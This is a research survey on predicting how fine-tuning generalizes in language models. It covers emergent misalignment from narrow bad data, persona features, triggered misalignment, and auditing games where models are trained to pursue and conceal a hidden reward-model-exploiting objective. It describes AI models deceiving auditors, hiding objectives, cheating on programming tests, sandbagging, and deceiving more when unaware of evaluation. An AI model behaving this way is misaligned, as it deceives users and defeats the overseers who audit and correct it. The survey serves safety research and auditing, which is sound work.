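There is some evidence that training history can reveal differences between language models that their current behavior does not. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made several versions of a model with about a billion parameters that differed only in the last 500 million tokens (word pieces) of pretraining. In one version, those tokens came from ordinary web pages. In another, they came from texts about harmful requests that included unsafe draft answers and criticism of them. All the versions then received the same fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterward, these two versions refused about equally often and scored within about a point of each other on tests of general ability and following instructions.

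Lu and colleagues then trained both versions further on the same pairs of better and worse answers. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the version that had ended its pretraining on web pages and by 24.0 points in the other. The safety texts gave this protection only if they came at the end of pretraining. Testing the two versions before the last stage would not have revealed the difference, although someone who knew their histories might have suspected it. The experiment measured refusals rather than goals and did not include a method for predicting the size of the effect from the training history.

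## Language models fine-tuned on narrow bad advice

Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of task can change its behavior on very different tasks, which developers usually don't expect. Betley and colleagues reported an example in a 2025 preprint that later appeared in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and gave no warning of it. Afterward, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results.

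The training examples fit at least two rules. A model could learn to write insecure code or to give harmful answers in general. Both rules produce the same code, but questions on other subjects distinguish them. A forecaster has to predict how far the bad behavior will spread, ideally before training the model.

### Fields and rates

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment from code to advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers from any of these fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi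 scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

The rate of misaligned answers varies a lot between experiments. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the rate from 0% to 40.7%. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found only a low rate in Qwen2.5-32B, though the misaligned answers were broad in content.

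Part of this variation comes from the grading, which another language model usually does. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, graded the same 547,156 answers in two ways. They found 25.4% unsafe using their own instructions, which ask whether the advice is unsafe, but only 4.3% misaligned using Betley and colleagues' instructions, which ask for a score of how aligned the answer is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the usual measure also does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability. A forecast of "the misalignment rate" therefore means little unless it specifies how the answers are graded.

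### Features for a misaligned persona

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the model's middle layer. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run both versions on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, and record the average activation of each latent.
2. Rank the latents by how much their activation rose, and keep 1,000 candidates.
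3. Steer the original model with each candidate by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations. Keep the latents that most increase misalignment, and check that subtracting them from the fine-tuned model reduces it.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining latents most strongly.

Of the ten latents that remained, the strongest activated on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer in the style of a comically evil character, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others activated on sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice.

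"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" suggests that a model learns many personas in pretraining, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious persona makes bad car advice more probable, which lowers the training loss, but the same persona also gives bad answers on other subjects. There is some support for this in the same study, where reasoning models trained by rewarding wrong answers sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

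The change in the toxic persona latent separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. It also gave an early warning when Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples. With only 5% insecure code or bad health advice, the latent was clearly more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

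However, the researchers had found this latent by studying models they already knew were misaligned, using prompts that elicited the misalignment. When they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. Someone reading those 100 might have become suspicious, but without prompts that elicit the bad behavior, they could not have tested which latents cause it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy, since the behavior was known and easy to grade, and the fine-tuning was brief.

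In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. They conclude that relevant content is not enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that the structure of the answers or phrasing typical of a language model is also important.

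### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also worked with directions in the activations in 2025, but they chose the trait first and then built a direction for it, called a persona vector. For the trait "evil", the construction goes roughly as follows:

1. Write several instructions that tell the model to be evil, and several that tell it to be kind.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which adapts the method, combines 20 prompts with five phrasings of the instruction to get 100 answers per trait.
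3. Have a judge model score how strongly the answers express the trait.
4. Average the activations for the evil answers, average them for the kind answers, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the persona vector v.
5. Add multiples of v to the activations without any instruction, and check that the answers become more evil.

Chen and colleagues used these vectors to predict how fine-tuning would change a model. The projection of an activation *a* onto the vector *v* is (*a* · *v*)/‖*v*‖, which measures how far *a* lies in the direction of the trait. Suppose *v* is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the average activation for the answers in a training set is (4, 3), its projection is (12 + 12)/5 = 4.8. If the average for the model's own answers to the same questions is (1, 0.5), its projection is (3 + 2)/5 = 1.0. The training answers lie much further in the evil direction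 than the model's own, so a developer would predict that fine-tuning will make the model more evil. Developers can use this calculation to screen data before training.

The forecast covers only traits that someone has thought to build a vector for, and building one sometimes fails. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits for which the standard procedure could not extract a direction, although using a vector taken from a related fine-tuned model could recover one.

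Researchers also disagree about whether different kinds of bad training data push a model in the same direction. Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that models misaligned by different datasets had very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, confirmed this for datasets written as ordinary advice, but not for insecure code. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice even made it more misaligned.

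This is hard to reconcile with a single direction for misalignment, but it doesn't rule out shared features. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona latent became more active after training on insecure code as well as on bad advice, even though the code model had the most distinctive mixture of latents. Two models may share a feature like this and still differ in a direction that averages over everything in their misaligned answers.

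### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues propose a different forecast, based on how close a new prompt is to the training data. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, in 12 combinations. Before fine-tuning, they ran each original model on the training prompts and averaged the activations. They then measured the cosine distance from this average to each of 822 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. After fine-tuning, a judge scored how evil the model's answer to each prompt was, from 0 to 100.

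The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. Because the distances come from the original model's internal features, a developer could make this forecast before training.

The correlation overstates how well the method would predict a single answer, because the researchers grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 and averaged the scores in each bin. They also chose the layer with the best correlation after seeing the results, though many other layers showed the same pattern. Open-endedness may help explain the correlation for the three advice datasets, since prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. It could not explain the correlation for insecure code.

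Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, made a similar forecast for individual questions, with more modest success. They measured each question's activations along 150 random directions before fine-tuning and used a regression to predict how harmless the answers would be afterward. On held-out questions, the regression accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness. They point out that the original model can't fully determine which questions get misaligned answers, since these differ when the same model is fine-tuned on different datasets.

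Li, Dai and colleagues take their results as evidence against the persona account. When they instructed a model to be evil instead of fine-tuning it, its answers showed no relation to distance. Rewriting the training data in another format, for example by turning medical advice into functions for the model to complete, also reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same. These findings are good evidence that fine-tuning does not simply switch the whole model to an evil character. They are weaker evidence against Wang and colleagues' version of the account, in which fine-tuning strengthens certain features, because fine-tuning might strengthen those features more on some prompts than on others.

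### Why models learn the broad rule

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about cars usually makes it behave badly on other subjects too, even though a model that gave bad advice only about cars would fit the examples just as well. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that the broad solution is more efficient, meaning that it reaches a low training loss with a smaller change to the weights, and more stable, meaning that the loss rises less when the weights change slightly. This is a kind of simplicity bias, since "be bad everywhere" is a simpler rule than "be bad, but only about cars", which needs an extra condition.

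The persona account may explain the efficiency, since the model already has features for malicious characters and fine-tuning only has to strengthen them. Reinforcement learning experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this account. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, yet rewarding wrong answers caused broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues infer that misalignment is "easy to specify".

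Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule during training on risky financial advice. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and clearly better behavior on other subjects, but found no meaningful difference once they had enough test answers. In most of their experiments, misalignment on other subjects grew as the training loss fell. They tried only a few kinds of schedule, so a narrow solution may exist that ordinary training rarely finds.

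*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust emergent misalignment is. Its experiments reproduced the effect, but the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. The paper also found only limited evidence for a stable internal sign of emergent misalignment.

### A line for bad behavior

Mukherjee and colleagues made a forecast without using internal features. They adapted the accuracy line that Miller and colleagues had found for image classifiers, replacing accuracy with the rate at which a model shows a certain behavior. They studied unsafe advice and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users too much, even when they are wrong. In the unsafe-advice experiments, they trained models on advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on the other field and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repair and social advice.

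They fine-tuned five models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Four were transformers and one, Falcon Mamba, has a different architecture. They varied the learning rate and, for the largest model, also the amount of data, the number of passes through it and other settings. For each pair of fields, they fitted

Φ⁻¹(rate outside the trained field) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained field)

The probit transform is infinite at 0% and 100%, so the rate for k bad answers out of n was calculated as (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). All five models followed roughly the same line. For training on medical advice and testing on home repair, the line accounted for 97% of the variation.

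The slope for this pair was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on the judge. For an example prediction, take a slope of 0.6 and a hypothetical calibration in which a model with a rate of 50% on medical questions has a rate of 40% on home repair.

1. The probit of 50% is 0 and the probit of 40% is −0.253, so the intercept α is −0.253.
2. A new model gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions. The probit of 90% is 1.282.
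3. The line gives −0.253 + 0.6 × 1.282 = 0.516.
4. Reversing the transform gives a predicted rate of about 70% on home repair.

If the new model had a rate of only 20% on medical questions, the prediction would be about 22%.

A line that fits five models closely may still predict a sixth poorly, so Mukherjee and colleagues also left out each model in turn, fitted the line to the other four, and predicted the omitted model's rates.

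| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model and fields | 50 | 40 |
| Median R² on the model left out | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Combinations with a negative R² | 7 | 0 |
| Median error, in percentage points | 10.1 | 9.9 |

A negative R² means the forecast did worse than always guessing the left-out model's own average. The worst case was OLMo-3-7B, trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, with an R² of −6.81. This was partly because its rates on cooking varied little, but its error of 14.3 points was also larger than usual. The typical errors for the two behaviors are almost the same, so the higher R² for sycophancy is probably due more to a wider range of rates than to a better forecast.

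The learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so some runs must have learned almost nothing. Including such weak models can raise R², as it does for image classifiers. An error of 10 percentage points is small when rates of unsafe advice range from near 0% to 98%, but too large for a developer who wants to know whether a model's rate is 1% or 5%.

The line also requires more than the distance measure. The developer must first fine-tune the model to measure its rate in the trained field, and someone must already have tested other models on the second field with the same judge. But the line predicts an actual rate, while distance only ranks the prompts.

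### Training only some of the layers

Mukherjee and colleagues found that most of the settings they varied moved a model along the line without changing the line. Neither weight decay nor LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights, had much effect on the slope. These settings reduced unsafe advice in other fields mainly by making the model learn less in the trained field.

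Restricting the training to a few layers did change the slope. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repair, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three for all ten pairs of fields, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

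A lower slope does not always mean less unsafe advice. If both lines passed through the hypothetical calibration point used above, they would give these predictions for home repair:

| Unsafe rate on medical questions | First three layers trained | Last three layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 23% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 71% | 59% |

The benefit should therefore appear mainly in models that have learned the bad behavior well, and the observed rates are consistent with this. Mukherjee and colleagues paired runs with nearly equal rates of bad behavior in the trained field. Across all pairs, training the last layers lowered the rate in other fields by a median of 2 percentage points. Among pairs in which both runs had a rate of at least 50% in the trained field, the median reduction was 28 points.

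The effect did not extend to sycophancy, which was about as common in a new field as in the trained one whichever layers the researchers trained. But in a test of a useful skill, answering questions about Wikipedia passages, training only the last layers again gave lower slopes on new kinds of text. The method may therefore also limit generalization that a developer wants.

Nobody has explained why depth matters. When Mukherjee and colleagues steered a model toward unsafe answers, the effect was strongest in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. These results don't support the obvious guess that the features behind broad misalignment are easier to reach from the early layers.

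### The prompt used in training

Developers often fine-tune a model under a fixed system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether the learned behavior would be limited to that prompt. They propose that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, also influences its behavior under other prompts. Training under a persona close to the default should therefore affect behavior under all prompts, with a more local effect if the persona is unusual.

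They trained 120 models, using two base models, 15 system prompts and four behaviors. One behavior was mentioning goblins, and another was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The forecast takes three steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, run the model on 10,000 web texts under the system prompt and average the activations at the last position of the input.
2. Do the same without a system prompt, which gives the default persona vector.
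3. Compute the cosine distance between the two averages, over a range of layers. A larger distance predicts narrower generalization.

Narrowness here is the rate of the behavior under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, when trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", did so 60.1% of the time under that prompt and 50.5% under others, a narrowness of 9.6 points. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviors, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama.

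Zhao and colleagues also tested whether changing the distance changes the outcome. They first used ordinary web text to train a model to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would without the prompt, which brought the persona close to the default. They then trained reward hacking under the same prompt, and its narrowness was −0.1 points instead of 18.5. The procedure reduced narrowness in all nine cases, which is stronger evidence that distance affects narrowness than the correlation alone. They caution that distance predicts only which training prompts will have narrower effects than others, not how far a given behavior will spread.

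### Misalignment behind a trigger

A behavior that appears only in contexts similar to its training data may be less harmful, but it is harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On Betley and colleagues' standard questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the researchers repeated the questions and added a system prompt with instructions to write the answer as a Python string, as in the coding examples, the rate rose to 22.3% for models trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for those trained on 90%.

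A topic can also trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the researchers said they were bored on a fishing trip, and never when they said they were bored on a road trip.

Further training on good examples may hide the problem in the same way. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1% with about 120 examples of correct code. Dubiński and colleagues trained such models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then passed the standard test but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with cues from the coding data. *An Emergent Mirage* gives another reason to distrust quick repairs. Realignment in its experiments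 at first seemed almost immediate, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

Any forecast based on ordinary prompts would miss these cases. Mukherjee and colleagues' line could cover fishing trips only if someone thought to test them as a separate field. Li, Dai and colleagues found that distance from the training data did not predict how misalignment changed when they paraphrased a prompt or added random tokens to it, so distance may not catch these cases either, even though a question that asks for a Python string resembles the coding examples. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' answers did better, but it requires answers from models that have already been fine-tuned.

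The toxic persona latent may be more useful here. It rose in Wang and colleagues' models when only 5% of the training data was insecure code, although the models showed no misalignment on the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on 5% insecure code give misaligned answers when asked for a Python string. The two groups diluted the code with different data, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the latent may have been responding to misalignment that the standard questions could not elicit. Measuring the latent in Dubiński and colleagues' models, using only prompts that don't ask for a Python string, would test this directly.

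## A language model with a hidden objective and the auditors who looked for it

Someone inspecting a new model usually doesn't know which fault to look for. Researchers can practice for this with an auditing game, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and others try to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game for their 2025 paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

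The flaw concerned reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, but the reward model's predictions can be wrong. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often favors answers with redundant spacing or invented content. A language model whose objective was to get high scores from reward models would exploit such biases even when this made its answers worse for the user.

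### Planting the objective

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how Marks and colleagues gave a model this objective:

1. They trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for unnecessary decimal places or for a country's population in parentheses.
2. They trained it to exploit these biases in its answers, using example answers and then reinforcement learning.
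3. They trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal the objective. One of the supposed biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in this kind of training, so hiding the objective was also a way of pursuing it.

A model could do well in the second stage either by learning a few dozen separate habits or by learning to do whatever reward models score highly. To distinguish the two, Marks and colleagues left some biases out of that stage and tested whether the model exploited them anyway.

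Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did the same in their replication, which used Llama 3.3 70B. They held out 5 of 51 biases and discarded every training example in which a held-out bias was applied or could have been. They scored each of the model's answers by how many biases it exploited, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one answer over another. After this training, the model exploited both the held-out biases and the trained ones more often. Ordinary fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone did not generalize in this way, so two models trained on the same documents could differ in whether they had learned the broader objective.

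The documents had described all the held-out biases, but the model had never practiced applying those descriptions. The test therefore shows that the model could act on them without such practice. It doesn't show that the model would look for biases nobody had described to it. An auditor would still want to foresee this kind of generalization, since someone who had noticed only the odd decimal places would not expect the same model to put chocolate in recipes.

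### How the auditors found it

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the objective. The count alone doesn't show how much their success depended on the model's internal features, since there were other ways to find the objective.

One way researchers looked for the hidden objective was to prompt the model in unusual formats. When they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of samples revealed something about reward model biases. When they had it continue a text that described an assistant behaving strangely, 11.4% did. At those rates, an auditor would have a 70% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer in 100 samples of the first kind, and a 91% chance in 20 samples of the second. Neither method requires access to the model's activations.

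Marks and colleagues' interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder, had also been trained on the synthetic documents that described the biases. Its features were therefore fitted to that material, which helped in finding the biases. An outside auditor would rarely have such a tool.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) offers better evidence about what each tool contributed, because AI agents can replay the game many times without remembering the answer. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability and the data search were both key to finding the objective. In one run, the agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too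 often, then confirmed this by asking it questions. Anthropic had used this same game to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate how often it would succeed on an unfamiliar model.

The agents' success therefore came partly from the model's internal features. These were a good source of hypotheses, but the agents also relied on the training data, and they needed to talk to the model to check what they had found.

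### A feature shared by many habits

The replicated model was harder to question because both unusual prompting formats essentially stopped working after the training in concealment. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then examined it with a standard sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. They ranked features by their activity just before the model's replies and looked at the top 20. One feature was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a movie, encouraging the user to vote or adding decimal places. It was also active on the documents that described the biases.

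An auditor could have used this feature to predict that the model would exploit the other biases in the documents. There would be little reason to expect one feature to accompany all of the model's habits if they were unrelated, and the feature's activity on the documents suggests that the model had connected those habits to what it had read about reward models. But the researchers already knew that the model exploited the other biases, and they did not test whether removing the feature would stop this. In the original Llama model, the feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical content, so an auditor who didn't know the objective might well have passed over it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues say they are unsure whether finding it would have helped an auditing team.

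### Fifty-six more models

*AuditBench* extends the game to 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate every model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could then make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was correct.

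| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings forced on the model's reply | No | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write the prompts, and none needed access to the audited model's internals. Steering models toward honesty was counterproductive because they often reported faults they didn't have.

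How much internal access helped depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior and trained the models to conceal it. In models that had learned the behavior from documents and received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training, the five tools with internal access raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had learned it from example conversations, the tools made almost no difference. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Over all 56 models, these changes nearly cancel out. The model in the original game had also learned from documents, so it may have been unusually easy to audit with internal access.

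Sometimes a tool revealed the right evidence, but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only passed the given tests. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

### Forecasting decisions instead of naming a flaw

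In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's decisions can be predicted, which is not quite the same as naming its hidden behavior. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input had ten fields, and a rule used between one and four of them. For example, a rule might allow an action only if oversight was low and logging was off. An automated forecaster saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and predicted the other 90.

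Some of the models had learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with an uncertainty of about two percentage points on each figure.

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation learned | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
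| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanations of its behavior were true, asking for them was the best method. An audit that doesn't control for this could credit an interpretability tool with something the auditor could have learned by asking the model. When the explanations were missing or false, only gradient-based methods helped. The best was relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer.

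The reason is that a model can represent a feature without using it. Zhong and colleagues calculated how strongly each tool responded to each field. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, but no more than about 2% for the sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, a method that translates a middle layer's activations into words. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being tested. For instance, the lens detected that the model had represented the car's color, whether or not color affected the decision.

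This is still an easier problem than forecasting OOD behavior, since the 90 unseen inputs came from the same distribution as the ten examples.

### Planted and naturally learned objectives

Auditing games can measure success because researchers deliberately trained the hidden objective into the model, but this training may leave traces that an accidental objective would not. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports that the behavioral changes from fine-tuning are concentrated in a dominant direction of the weight changes, which makes them easier to isolate. A flaw that developed gradually over a long training run might be spread across more directions.

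The hidden-objective model was also trained on thousands of words about its own flaw. A model that instead learned to exploit a reward model by trial and error might not represent its behavior in terms of a reward model, so there might be no such concept to find. *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), an audit of models that deliberately underperform on tests, raises the same possibility for models that develop this behavior naturally, which might not represent it as deliberate. In the worst case, as with the CoinRun agent, training may not have produced a single objective.

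One remedy is to let the flaw arise more naturally. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that a model with a planted flaw should come from a plausible version of the real model's training, because its representations are then more likely to match the real model's.

Planting a behavior crudely can also make internal tools look less effective than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that 80 of the *Pando* models had lost some of their general ability to converse. They retrained these models on the same rules with DPO, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In another set of models, with planted biases in medical decisions, an internal tool found more of the racial bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models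 with better chat quality. So no simple correction would turn a success rate on planted models into one for natural models.

The alternative is to study behavior that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search ordinary conversations for unexpected answers and test what caused them by editing the prompt. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. With the parameters renamed a and b, it made this mistake in 1 of 30.

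A second agent then had to predict whether such an edit would change the behavior. It could read the conversation, and in some runs it could also read activations using a sparse autoencoder or one of two systems that describe them in ordinary language. None of the three tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for agents from three developers, although the same kinds of tools had helped in games with planted flaws.

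The tools usually detected both the cause and the behavior, but both were already visible in the conversation. When an edit really changed the behavior, one of the language-based tools stated that the cause produced the behavior only 0.6% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that intervene on the activations, because an agent allowed to intervene could just run the experiment. The result therefore applies only to methods that read activations, and methods that intervene might do better.

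### Internal measurements before release

Anthropic uses some of the same tools on the models it sells and reports the results in a system card, which describes the tests it ran before release. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it used sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs (which trace how features contribute to an answer) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

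According to the technology site allthings.how, the April assessment of Claude Opus 4.7 found that suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated increased its deceptive behavior more than it had in earlier models, and Anthropic had not fully resolved this finding before release. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimates how often its models recognize that they are being tested. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concluded that the model had no new concerning alignment properties compared with Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk.

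None of these examples states a checkable forecast, which would have to name a new situation, a behavior and an expected rate. They all come from one company, so another system card could contain one. The Opus 4.7 result comes closest, because it implies that the model will deceive people more often when it doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic could use it to predict a rate of deception and compare that with records of real use, though suppressing a representation may also disturb the model in ways that real use does not.

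Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, say that system cards more often use these tools to support claims about what a model believed, such as that it thought bypassing a permission check was legitimate. Such a claim is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it believed otherwise, and nobody has tested that prediction. The researchers recommend treating such causal claims as no more than suggestive. Most of the case studies also lack a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript, so readers usually can't tell how much the internal measurements added.
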